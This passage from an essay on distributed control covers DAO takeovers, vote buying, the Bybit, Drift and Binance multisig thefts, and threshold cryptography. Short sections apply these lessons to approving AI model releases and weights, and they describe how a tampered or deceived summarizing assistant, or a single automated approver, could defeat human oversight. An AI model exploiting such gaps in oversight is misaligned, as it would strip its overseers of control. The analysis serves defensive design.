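This fits badly with the claim that a trusted party could have blocked all five failed attacks. *On Exercising Governance Power* gives only totals for the ten attacks, so it may have counted Indexed Finance as a success for the attacker, or left it out. But in the same research team's other 2026 paper, Pahari and colleagues credit last-minute votes with saving the treasury. It is safer to conclude that trusted parties were available in most of the failed attacks and that votes sometimes worked too.

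Votes did not reliably stop takeovers, though. Members of Build Finance defeated one in February 2022 after someone raised the alarm on Discord. The attacker moved their tokens to another account and tried again the next day. This time nobody noticed, and Build lost about $470,000. Defenders who rely on votes have to win every time, because an attacker who keeps the tokens can try again cheaply.

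### Which DAOs could repeat it

Of the 48 DAOs in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, 15 had no trusted party that could stop a malicious proposal. Seven had all three of Compound's weaknesses: anyone could buy votes and use them quickly, nothing prevented vote sniping, and nobody had a veto.

Uniswap would be expensive to capture, even though it is one of the seven. An attacker would need tokens worth about $303 million to match all the votes cast on its recent proposals, compared with $11.6 million for Compound. Both figures come from *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026), which priced the votes on ten recent proposals at each of five DAOs.

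The 15 unprotected DAOs must all be among the 24 that vote on the blockchain, where software carries out the result. The other 24 vote for free on a website called Snapshot and usually rely on the signers of a multisig to carry out the decision. Those signers can refuse, which gives them a veto whether or not the DAO planned one.

### Who holds the votes

A DAO can have thousands of voters and still depend on very few of them. In October 2026, the largest delegate held a median of 42% of delegated votes across 52 DAOs, and the ten largest together held 98%, according to Madhwal and colleagues. They found a median Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of delegates who together hold more than half the delegated votes, of two.

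The quorum offers little protection when votes are this concentrated. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could compare the quorum with delegates' votes, the largest delegate could meet it alone. That delegate would still need to win the vote, and a large delegate may well be the one who defeats an attacker. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum exceeded all delegated votes combined, which locked the DAO out of passing any proposal until more holders delegated their tokens.

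Pahari and colleagues found that the top ten holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of 48 DAOs. They traced part of this concentration to three practices that DAOs had adopted for good reasons.

Registration can keep a DAO's own tokens out of its votes, but it also excludes many ordinary holders. In the 36 DAOs that require registration, holders had registered only 21% of eligible tokens on average. Many of the rest were on exchanges, where customers usually can't vote with their tokens. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote in Uniswap in 2022, but a strong public outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake.

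Fifteen DAOs require holders to lock up, or stake, their tokens in order to vote. This should deter a buyer who plans to sell straight after an attack, and Pahari and colleagues found no successful or attempted token acquisition at a DAO that used staking. However, some DAOs reward holders for locking their tokens for as long as four years. Many holders don't want to wait that long to sell, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which keeps the votes and gives them a tradable substitute. One intermediary, Convex, now has 53% of the voting power in Curve, and another, Aura, has 65% in Balancer. Staking made these DAOs harder to take over by buying tokens on the open market, but an attacker who won over the intermediary would have a majority of the votes.

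Delegation also tends to concentrate votes, because most DAOs let a holder assign votes to only one delegate. It raised the top ten accounts' share by 19.5 percentage points in Gitcoin, but made almost no difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow it.

Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, see delegation more favorably because they compare it with not voting. Suppose half of all tokens go unused, and a few large holders oppose a proposal that the other voters favor two to one. The large holders can defeat it with just 12.6% of all tokens. The other voters' 37.4% splits into 24.9% in favor and 12.5% against, so the large holders bring the total against to 25.1%. If the inactive holders delegated their votes to several different people, the large holders would have much less influence.

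The paper also proposes a measure that doesn't treat every account as a separate voter. It groups voters whose interests are aligned into blocs, then calculates how evenly the tokens are spread among the blocs. In its simplest form, the score is

−log₂(share of all tokens held by the largest bloc)

so a largest bloc with half of the tokens gives a score of 1, and one with an eighth gives 3. If someone who owns half the tokens spreads them over 100 accounts, a count of accounts will suggest that control has become more distributed. The bloc score stays at 1.

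This is close to what matters for correlated failure, but interests are hard to observe. Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from voting records, which look the same whether people vote together because someone controls them or because they independently reached the same view. They suggest giving less weight to proposals that nearly everyone would support, such as security fixes, but this only partly solves the problem.

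### Giving large holders less weight

Many people have proposed reducing the power of large holders by giving them fewer votes per token. Under quadratic voting, an account with w tokens gets √w votes, so 10,000 tokens earn only 100 votes. But the rule applies to accounts, and one person can open many. Someone who divides w tokens equally among n accounts gets

n × √(w/n) = √(nw)

votes. With 100 accounts, the same 10,000 tokens earn 1,000 votes. Quadratic voting therefore brings back the advantage of Sybil identities.

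Bennett and colleagues proved that every rule based only on an account's balance has this problem. If an account with m tokens gets f(m) votes, and f(m) is more than zero, someone with a tokens can split them across about a/m accounts and collect about (a/m) × f(m) votes. That total grows in proportion to a, however steeply the rule discounts large accounts. Transaction fees don't change this as long as each extra account costs about the same. If each costs the equivalent of c tokens, the attacker's total under quadratic voting approaches a/(2√c). Higher fees therefore make votes more expensive, but the total still grows in proportion to the attacker's tokens.

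To estimate the effect, Bennett and colleagues replayed 50 real proposals and calculated what it would have cost to match everyone who voted.

| DAO | One vote per token | Quadratic voting, with the attacker's tokens split among accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
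| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

The costs fall so much because the rule discounts the votes of honest holders who keep their tokens in one account, while the attacker avoids most of the discount by splitting tokens across accounts. The figures assume that those holders would not split their tokens too and that nobody else would turn out to vote against the attacker. If everyone split their tokens, voting would be close to one vote per token, with extra fees.

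Discounting large holders' votes can work if each person gets only one account, but that requires checking identities. Some people will refuse to provide biometric data or documents, and an attacker may be able to buy other people's credentials. Bennett and colleagues therefore suggest combining rules. A proposal might have to pass both a vote weighted by tokens and a vote that discounts large holders, so that splitting tokens across accounts would defeat only the second. Optimism, another DAO, has two houses, one with a vote per token and one with a vote per approved citizen.

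### The price of a small vote

If tokens are spread among thousands of people, nobody can win by persuading two delegates. But Feichtinger and colleagues, following Vitalik Buterin, argue that small votes can be cheap to buy. A holder might stand to lose $50 if an attack succeeds, but have only a one in a thousand chance of casting the deciding vote. Selling the vote then costs the holder an expected 5 cents, so an offer of a dollar is tempting. If enough holders sell, the attack succeeds and they each lose $50.

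Fábrega and colleagues make the opposite point, that a briber facing many small holders has to corrupt and coordinate more people. Both points can be true, since spreading out the tokens lowers the price of each vote but increases the number of deals. On a blockchain, software can make those deals automatically and check that each seller voted as promised. A secret ballot would prevent that check, but Illuvium's encrypted ballot doesn't, because Illuvium reveals every vote after the count.

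Delegates vote with tokens that belong to other people, so they lose little if an attack destroys the tokens' value. But many are publicly known and could lose their reputation, or face criminal charges, for taking a bribe.

Venus, a lending service, was nearly taken over this way in September 2021. A proposal would have given a new group, "Team Bravo", authority over its voting and finances, and promised supporters tokens worth $29 million. A majority voted in favor, but Venus's developers canceled the result on their own authority.

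### Blocking and acting

The developers saved Venus's treasury by overruling its voters, which a DAO is supposed to make impossible. If a few people can cancel any decision, an attacker can bribe or threaten them, so the system again has the central point of attack that distribution was meant to remove.

This objection is right that the veto authority is a target, but it overstates what an attacker gains by capturing it. A party that can only block proposals can't spend the treasury or change the software. To take the money, an attacker has to win the vote and also get past the veto. Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing the vote and, independently, a 5% chance of capturing the veto authority. Adding the veto lowers the chance of theft from 5% to 0.25%, but it creates a 5% chance that the attacker can block everything the members decide.

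That calculation assumes an honest veto authority always notices an attack. If it misses one attack in five, the veto fails 24% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), and the chance of theft rises to 1.2%. Most of the remaining risk then comes from inattention, as at Yuan. If the system requires approval instead of allowing a veto, nothing happens until the approvers sign, so an approver who doesn't respond causes delay or lockout but lets no attack through.

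Many DAOs go further and give a small group the power to act. The multisig signers who carry out Snapshot votes are supposed to follow the result, but the votes don't bind them. Capturing enough of these signers could be worth as much as capturing the whole DAO. Half of the 48 DAOs vote this way, and the objection is much stronger for them than for a DAO with a simple veto.

Even a pure veto can serve its holder's interests. Shortly before Yam's team blocked the takeover, token holders had voted on Snapshot to let themselves exchange each token, then trading at $0.11, for a share of the treasury worth $0.25. The team called for another vote, and the holders got what they had voted for only months later. Delay can help whoever benefits from the current arrangement, and a captured veto holder could also demand payment for letting proposals through.

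Members therefore need a way to replace the veto authority without its consent, or they may be stuck with it. But if a simple token vote can remove it at once, a buyer can start by removing it. Something similar happened in 2020 at Steemit, a blockchain-based social network whose token holders elected 20 "witnesses" to run it. When the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought about 30% of the tokens, the witnesses froze them. Both sides then fought to install their own witnesses, and Sun eventually won control. The witnesses were a weak check because they were elected by the same kind of votes that Sun was buying. A slow removal process would at least give members time to respond.

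Blocking is also useless once an action has taken effect. Madhwal and colleagues describe a faulty upgrade, approved by Compound's members in September 2021, that gave out COMP tokens by mistake. Correcting it took time because it required another vote. Delays like this create pressure to let a few people act quickly, and Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) note in *Slaying the Dragon* that quick central decisions often work better in a crisis. A power to pause is a narrower option. In November 2023, Aave, another lending service, paused the markets affected by a security flaw and left the recovery to its ordinary voting process. Madhwal and colleagues recommend judging such powers by what they cover, what triggers them, who holds them, how long they last, and whether members can review or reverse their use.

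An AI model with several controllers could use the same division. A committee that can only reject new versions can't insert hidden behavior or publish the weights, so an attacker has less reason to capture it. But if the version already running is dangerous, a captured committee could do serious harm by blocking the fix, so someone else would need the power to pause the model. The committee would also have to review any release of weights beforehand, because a veto couldn't undo it.

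## Bybit and Drift: valid signatures obtained by deception

Many DAOs leave the final step to the signers of a multisig, who can refuse to carry out a bad decision. This safeguard works only if the signers know what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and in April 2026 they took about $280 million from the trading platform Drift. Both times the thieves used genuine signatures from people who thought they were approving something else.

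### What a multisig promises

An ordinary digital wallet has one secret key. Anyone who copies the key can sign payments, and on most blockchains nobody can reverse a payment. A multisig wallet requires signatures from several keys, which different people normally keep on different devices, so a thief has to steal several keys.

Owners often protect the keys further. A hardware wallet is a small device that stores a key and signs with it internally, so the key never reaches a computer that might carry malicious software. A cold wallet keeps its keys offline and suits savings, while a hot wallet stays connected to the internet for everyday payments. Bybit lost the money from a cold multisig, so stealing the keys would have meant taking several of them, all kept offline.

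None of this helps signers understand what they approve. A signature covers a string of data that few people can read, so signers depend on software to translate it into something like "move these coins to our other wallet". The blockchain checks only for k valid signatures, so a multisig doesn't guarantee that k people understood what they were signing. If all the signers get their translation from one source, whoever controls it can deceive them all.

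### Bybit: the same false screen for every signer

Bybit's signers used a web page run by Safe, a company whose multisig software serves many organizations. The attackers broke into Safe's systems and left Bybit's alone. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), they compromised one Safe developer's laptop and hijacked the developer's open sessions with Amazon's cloud service, which got them past the second login check. They then altered the code behind the web page. NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that the page kept working normally except when Bybit was about to carry out a transaction.

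The attackers had the altered code ready days in advance. On February 21, 2025, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, and their signatures gave the attackers control of the cold wallet. Two minutes after the transaction went through, someone replaced the altered files with new versions, according to the security firm Sygnia, whose findings are reported in Cybersecurity Help's *$1.5B Bybit heist linked to a compromised developer machine within Safe{Wallet} infrastructure*. Five days later, Bybit and Safe traced the attack to a Safe developer's machine. Safe later attributed the attack to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

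Bybit's wallet needed approval from several signers, but an attacker only had to compromise one developer at another company, who would not have appeared on any list of the wallet's holders. The same laptop also exposed other organizations. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reported that, according to Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, attackers could in theory have exploited anyone who used Safe's multisig service. Two companies with no signers in common could therefore have lost their wallets on the same day.

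The signers may have had a second screen to check. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes Changpeng Zhao, a former chief executive of Binance, asking how the attackers got past the verification step on several signers' Ledgers, a brand of hardware wallet with its own small display. He asked whether this was "blind signing", in which the device shows data that the signer can't interpret, or whether the signers had failed to check properly. The right fix depends on the answer. If the devices showed nothing intelligible, all the signers relied on the same source of information. If the devices showed the real transaction and nobody looked, Bybit already had an independent check and needed to make people use it.

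### The dispute between Bybit and Safe

Bybit and Safe each published findings favorable to themselves. On February 26, Bybit blamed the compromised credentials of a Safe developer, which had allowed the attacker to "totally deceive signers". It added that two outside firms it had hired, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign of a breach in its own systems. Safe said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in its blockchain programs or its website's source code, according to Yellow's *Safe Wallet Acknowledges Its Security Breach Played Role in $1.5bn Bybit Hack*. Safe also hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. In early March, Safe repeated that the attackers had compromised only its user interface, not the program that controls the wallet, as Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack* reported.

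These statements may all be true. The attackers didn't need a flaw in Safe's source code, because they changed the copy of the code that Bybit's signers received. They didn't need to break into Bybit's systems either, because the signers themselves sent them the money. Each side paid its own investigators, but this is less worrying because the investigators agree that the attack started on the Safe developer's machine.

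Zhao complained that Safe's statement used vague language to brush over the issues. He used to run one of Bybit's competitors, but the criticism seems fair. A company that protects billions of dollars should not let an intruder change its live website by compromising one laptop. Bybit seems to have relied on one supplier's page to show its signers what they were doing with $1.5 billion. This second mistake undid the distribution of control. Customers can't prevent every breach at a supplier, but they can keep one breach from deceiving all their signers at once.

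### Drift: six months of meetings

At Drift, the attackers deceived the signers one at a time. Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people trade perpetual futures, which are bets on prices with no expiry date. According to QuillAudits, the platform held more than $550 million. A Security Council with five signers had administrative power over the platform.

In the autumn of 2025, a group approached Drift contributors at a large cryptocurrency conference and said they worked for a quantitative trading firm that wanted to use the platform. They were technically fluent and had verifiable professional backgrounds. Over the next six months, they sought out particular contributors at conferences in several countries and discussed trading strategies with them in a Telegram group. Trading firms normally deal with Drift this way, so the contributors had little reason to be suspicious.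 According to CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update*, which summarizes Drift's disclosure, the group also staged integrations with the platform, shared malicious tools and apps that exposed contributors' devices, and quickly wiped the evidence after the theft.

Drift blamed a North Korean state-affiliated group that security researchers call UNC4736. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* notes that Mandiant had linked the same group to the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024. In that theft, the attackers posed as a known contact and sent malware through a messaging platform. The Drift attackers met people face to face, which took far more effort, and stole more than five times as much.

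A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within minutes if nobody submits it. A feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid until somebody does, which helps when signers aren't all available at once. By March 23, 2026, the attackers were preparing to use this feature. On March 26 or 27 (accounts differ), the council moved to a new arrangement in which any two of the five signers could act without a timelock. Blockaid says that the attackers already had enough signatures to control the old council, and that on March 30 they obtained one from a member of the new council. This gave them the two signatures they needed.

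How the attackers persuaded the signers is less clear. BlockSec (2026) mentions phishing or misleading signing requests, and Drift referred to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals", according to Briefly's *Drift Loses $285 Million in Durable Nonce Social Engineering Attack*. The six months of personal contact may have led directly to the signatures, or only to the infected devices that made obtaining them possible. Either way, the attackers did not need to copy a signer's secret key. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol exploit* found no leaked keys and no bug in Drift's blockchain programs.

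At 16:05 UTC on April 1, the attackers submitted the signed transactions and within seconds became Drift's administrators. They took about $280 million according to Garcia (2026) in Fortune, or $285.3 million by BlockSec's estimate. Drift announced the same day that it had lost control of the council's powers.

The attackers needed only two of the council's five signatures, so they captured it without deceiving a majority, and the other three members had no chance to object. A 2-of-5 scheme stops being safer than a single holder when each member's risk of compromise exceeds about 13%, and the risk may well be higher than that for people whom a hostile state has spent six months befriending.

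The attack seems to have been preventable even after the second signature, the moment when Blockaid says it "became inevitable". The transactions had not yet taken effect, and when the council changed its arrangement in March, the attackers had to get a new signature. A second change before April 1 might have forced them to start again. But the members would have needed a reason to make that change, and those who had signed apparently didn't know what they had approved.

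### Binance: valid signatures, but whose approval?

In the largest theft of this kind, on October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The method looks similar, since Binance's own systems signed the thieves' transactions, but it is not clear that control of the money was distributed.

In its report of November 3, Binance traced the attack to June (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). An engineer on the wallet team clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work the engineer and several colleagues did. In September they contacted a second engineer through a job-hunting platform, posing as a possible employer. The second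 engineer went through several rounds of fake interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). A coding test at the end contained malware.

On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one they had targeted in June. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs payments from Binance's wallets. Five hot wallets sent 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to the attackers within four minutes. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the group behind the Bybit attack. North Korea denies this.

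Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. This fits the analysis by the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, which, according to Heffernan's *Binance* (2026), found that the wallets had produced valid signatures for the attacker on one blockchain after another. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) suggested that the attackers may have hijacked "the system that tells the vault to release money" without stealing the key to the vault.

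The number of people or machines that had to approve these payments is not public. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026) reports that Binance called its report a first one, said it would withhold some technical details to avoid helping other attackers, and promised an independent review. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) notes that exchanges generally let hot wallets pay out without a person approving each payment, because customers want their money quickly. One of the wallets involved had sent almost 19 million transactions, too many for people to check by hand.

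The Binance theft therefore doesn't count as a failure of distributed control. If one automated service decided what to sign, the attackers captured a single holder, which supports the case for distributing control. Binance may have divided a key among several servers, but servers that all took instructions from the same service would not have been independent holders.

The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was that the AI tool belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. Through this tool, an intruder with access to one employee's computer gained access to two more. If those three engineers had been the signers of a multisig, an intruder who reached one of them could have reached them all, even though each had a separate machine and login.

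By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Donnelly estimated that the attacker still held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. Much of the recovery thus depended on someone having the power to block transfers, which many cryptocurrencies are designed not to give anyone.

### Which remedies would have helped

Much of the advice after these thefts came from companies with something to sell. QuillAudits recommends monitoring, and Blockaid argues that its own automated co-signer could have protected Drift. Their recommendations may be right, and the details of each theft give some idea of which would have worked. The judgments about Binance are the least certain because little is known about its approval process.

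| Remedy | Bybit | Drift | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More signers | Little use if all of them relied on Safe's page | Some help, since the attackers would have needed a third signature | Unknown |
| Independent display of what is signed | Probably decisive | Probably helpful, on a device the attackers had not reached | Useful only as an automatic check |
| Delay before control changes hands | Helpful if someone looked outside Safe's page | Probably decisive | Little use, since the thieves made ordinary payments |
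| Limits on what signatures can do | Could have prevented the handover | Could have prevented the handover | Could have capped the loss |

Requiring more signatures helps when the attacker has to deceive each signer separately. If Drift's attackers had an independent 30% chance of deceiving each council member, raising the threshold from two to three would have cut their chance of success from 47% to 16%. The real improvement would probably have been smaller, because the same attackers were building relationships with several contributors who talked to one another. Requiring more signatures would not have helped at Bybit if every signer relied on Safe's page, which would have shown them all the same routine transfer.

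Four Pillars blamed Drift's loss on the low threshold and the lack of further safeguards, and contrasted Drift with Resolv, which had no multisig and had collapsed ten days earlier. A multisig that fails may still be better than a single key. Thefts that are abandoned because they would require three keys are rarely reported, so a list of thefts can't show how often multisigs work.

#### An independent display

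Each signer can check a transaction with separate software, on a separate device, before approving it. The number of different displays a group needs depends on its threshold. Suppose that signers always refuse a bad transaction when their display shows it correctly, and that the attacker controls one display. The attack succeeds if at least k signers use that display. So no more than k − 1 signers should share one, which means that n signers need at least

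n ÷ (k − 1), rounded up

different displays. A 3-of-5 group needs three, with two signers on each of the first two and one on the last. A 4-of-5 group needs only two. A 2-of-5 group like Drift's needs five, because any two signers who share a display can be deceived together. This is another reason to avoid low thresholds.

The displays must also be independent of each other. Two web pages that fetch their translation from the same company count as one display. A hardware wallet that shows an unreadable string doesn't count, because its owner still has to trust the web page. A second program on an infected laptop might not have helped Drift's signers, because the attackers could perhaps have altered both programs. The display should also have told the signers that their approval would not expire.

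Probably no person reviewed Binance's payments, so a better screen would have changed nothing. A separate automated system could have compared each outgoing payment with customers' requests and blocked any that no customer had asked for. Heffernan similarly recommends using something other than the signing machine to check what a key authorizes. The article also promotes post-quantum cryptography, which protects against future computers that could forge signatures, but it would not have helped here because nobody forged a signature.

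Blockaid's co-signer is an automated version of an independent display. It examines a transaction and withholds its signature if the transaction looks dangerous. This could have stopped the handover at Drift if the council had needed that signature to act. But if thousands of organizations adopted the same co-signer, it would be a shared component like Safe's page, and a fault in it could block legitimate payments. Attackers who captured it would still need the other signatures to steal anything, so it is safer as one of several required signers than as the only source of information for all the signers.

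#### Delays

A timelock works even if every signer has made a mistake, provided that somebody notices the pending action and can cancel it. With a two-day timelock, for example, the transfer of administrative power at Drift would have been visible for two days before it took effect. The three members who had not signed could have objected, and the two who had signed would have learned what they had approved.

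At least one of the signatures in the Drift attack was ready on March 30, and the attackers waited until April 1. Only they knew about this delay, because a signed transaction can stay private until somebody submits it. A useful rule therefore needs two time limits. Approvals should expire soon after signing, and approved actions should take effect only after they have been public for some time. Quick expiry would have forced the attackers to obtain both signatures at nearly the same moment.

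The case for a timelock is weaker at Bybit. Companies need to move money between their own wallets, and the signers thought they were making an ordinary transfer. A delay that applied only to changes of control would still have held up the handover, and that might have alerted Bybit. But if the signers had looked up the pending action on Safe's page, they might have seen another false description, so someone would have had to check it elsewhere.

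Security councils often act without delay because they have to respond to emergencies. They can keep this ability by setting different delays for different powers, as some DAOs do with vetoes and pauses. An order to stop trading could take effect immediately, while appointing a new administrator could take several days.

QuillAudits argues that alerts would have saved Drift, for example an alert that the council now required only two signatures and had no timelock. Users could have withdrawn their money after that warning. The council would have learned less, since it had made the change itself. QuillAudits also recommends an alert when administrative control moves to an unknown address. Without a timelock, that alert would have arrived after the takeover, and the defenders would have had to act before the new administrators did.

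#### Limits on each signature

The last remedy limits the damage when deception succeeds. A wallet's rules can allow routine approvals to send money only to a short list of the company's own accounts, up to a daily maximum, and require a slower procedure to change the rules. Under such rules, a routine approval at Bybit could not have given away control of the wallet.

Binance could have used a spending cap. If its hot wallets could have paid out at most $100 million an hour without separate approval, the attackers could have taken less than 2% of what they took in the roughly 20 minutes when most of the money left. The right cap depends on how much customers normally withdraw, and a low one would delay honest customers on busy days. But after the theft Binance had to suspend all deposits and withdrawals, which delayed everyone for much longer.

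Limits fail if the people they restrain can remove them. QuillAudits notes that Drift had circuit breakers, rules that halt unusual activity, but the attackers were able to switch them off once they became administrators. The signers whom such a rule limits must not be able to change it, or at least not without a delay.

### Approving changes to an AI system

AI companies can use a similar arrangement for decisions such as releasing a new model, changing its training code or copying its weights. Suppose three of five senior engineers must approve each change, and all five ask the same AI assistant to summarize it. If someone tampers with the assistant, or the assistant misreads a carefully written change, all five will get the same false summary. Each engineer has a separate key and makes a separate judgment, but because they all rely on that summary, they are no more independent than Bybit's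 signers were.

By the rule above, these five engineers would need at least three separate sources of information. Using assistants from three companies would help, but perhaps less than it seems, because text that deceives one model often deceives others. At least one source should be a person reading the actual change. It would be especially bad if the model that wrote a change also wrote the only summary the approvers see.

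A model's new weights are harder to check than a payment. A payment has an amount and a destination, which a reliable display can show on one line. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, so approvers must rely on test results. Instead of independent displays, they need independent tests, run by different people with different tools. If one team runs all the tests on one set of servers, an attacker who controls those servers can give every approver the same reassuring report.

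Approvers should also make sure that the model they tested is the one that goes into use. They can do this by signing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. This would prevent an attacker from swapping the files after the tests, as long as the approvers compute the fingerprint themselves. It would not protect against hidden faults that the tests missed.

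Delays and limits are easier to apply to AI systems. An approval to release one version should expire, and it should not include the power to change who approves the next. A company can often withdraw a bad update from its own servers, so a short delay may be enough for routine changes. Publishing weights is irreversible, so it justifies a long delay and a review by people outside the group that approved it.

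The Binance theft also points to a problem with AI agents that request permission thousands of times a day. People can't examine that many requests, so a company will be tempted to let software approve them, as exchanges do with withdrawals. The company may then have five people approve rare, important decisions while a single automated service approves everything else. If that service can also approve access to the weights or to the approvers' computers, an attacker who compromises it can bypass the five people.

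## The IACR election and the internet's root key: shared keys that held, and their cost

The signers at Bybit and Drift kept their keys but lost control because they approved things they did not understand. Cryptography can't prevent that, but it can guarantee that the keys are useless to any group smaller than the threshold. In the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), that guarantee held, but too few keys were available to reveal who had won. The root key used to authenticate internet domain names has similar protection, and in 2020 its operator twice had trouble getting access to it.

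### Splitting a secret

In 1979 Adi Shamir published a better way to divide a key among three people than giving each of them a third of its digits. If the digits were split that way, two of the people would know most of the key and could guess the rest, and an outsider who stole one piece would have less left to guess. Shamir's method uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

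Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and writes down the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is the value at x = 0. The holders receive the values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 (from 13) and 5 (from 16).

The first two holders see the value change from 10 to 2 in one step, which is −8, or 3 modulo 11. They step back once from 10 and get 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third holders see a rise of 3 in one step, so they step back twice from 2 and get 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. The first and third see a change of −5 over two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so they also get 7.

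One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has. The first holder knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than before. Real systems use a far larger number than 11, and for a threshold of k they replace the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

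A dishonest holder can still cause the wrong secret to be recovered. If the second holder reports 3 instead of 2, the first two holders will calculate a slope of 4 and a secret of 6, with no sign of an error. Adding the third share would show that the three points don't lie on one line, but not who lied. Many systems therefore publish extra values that holders can use to check each share.

Holders can also renew their shares without changing the secret. They add to their shares the values of a random line that passes through zero, such as 5x, which turns 10, 2 and 5 into 4, 1 and 9. Any two new shares still give 7, but combining the first holder's old share with the second holder's new one gives 8. A thief who collects shares slowly has to start again after each renewal, as long as the holders destroy their old shares.

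### Signing without assembling the key

To use a secret split with Shamir's scheme, the holders must put it back together, and whoever controls the computer on which they do this gets all of it. With a threshold signature, each holder instead uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one without the full key ever existing in one place.

The same shares can illustrate this. In one family of schemes, the signer converts the message to a number and raises it to the power of the secret key. Take a message that converts to 2, and work modulo 23, where powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps. With the full key, the signature is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Without the full key, the first holder computes 2¹⁰, which leaves 12, and the second computes 2², which is 4. On the line above, the secret equals twice the first share minus the second, so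 anyone can combine the two parts as

12² ÷ 4 = 36 = 13 (modulo 23)

This is the correct signature, and nobody had to calculate 7. An outsider could find the shares by trial and error with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent of working back from 12 to 10 with numbers of realistic size.

The person who first drew the line would still know the secret. To avoid this, each holder can choose a random secret, split it among the others and add up the shares they receive. The key is then the sum of all the secrets, and nobody knows that sum. *REACTIVE*, a study by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira of how election systems divide their keys, shows that this setup is easy to get wrong. One of the few published versions designed for elections was insecure if most participants were dishonest, because one of them could learn the whole key while the honest participants saw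 nothing unusual. The voting system Belenios cited that version but had added a check, and the study proves that the check works.

A threshold signature looks like any other signature, so outsiders can't tell which holders took part. A multisig usually leaves a public record of who approved what, which helps people trace what happened after something goes wrong.

### An election nobody could count

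The IACR runs the main academic conferences in cryptography and has about 2,500 members. From October 17 to November 16, 2025, its members voted to fill three director and four officer positions (IACR, 2025). They used Helios, an online voting system that adds up ballots while they are still encrypted, so the trustees need to decrypt only the totals.

The three members of the election committee served as trustees. In Helios, each trustee creates a separate secret key, and the key that decrypts the result is the sum of all three. Two trustees can't work out the sum because the third key could be any number. This protects the votes even if two trustees are dishonest, but it also means that nobody can decrypt the result if one key is lost.

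On November 21, the committee announced that one trustee had "irretrievably lost their private key" (IACR, 2025). The committee called this an honest mistake and noted that the public Helios page showed that two trustees had submitted their part of the decryption and one had not. It voided the election and opened a new one the same day, with the same candidates and electoral roll, to run until December 20. Moti Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, whose term as president was ending, took his place. The committee also promised written instructions for trustees and a 2-of-3 threshold.

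heise online's *WTF* remarked that the association had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing their key, requiring all three gives a 14% risk of lockout, compared with 0.7% for a 2-of-3 scheme. The price of the lower threshold is that two trustees can now read individual votes or learn the result early. They can't quietly change the result, because Helios lets outsiders check the count without any secret key. For a professional society, that seems a good trade. Voters who could lose their jobs over a vote might reasonably prefer the old rule with better backups.

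Benaloh and colleagues had already called the all-trustees rule "even more fragile than the single-key protocol" and described a simple remedy. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, so any two together have all three, but none can decrypt anything alone. The association could have used this in its first election even though, according to Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), Helios had no built-in option for a lower threshold. At UCLouvain, a Belgian university that had used Helios years earlier, trustees kept backup copies of their keys on USB sticks.

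Nobody seems to have tried to corrupt the IACR's trustees, so the election shows a drawback of sharing keys but not how well the arrangement would have resisted an attack. The harm was also unusually small. The association lost 34 days, but its members still knew whom they wanted to elect and could vote again. Owners locked out of a digital wallet would have no similar way to recover its contents.

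### Who really has the keys

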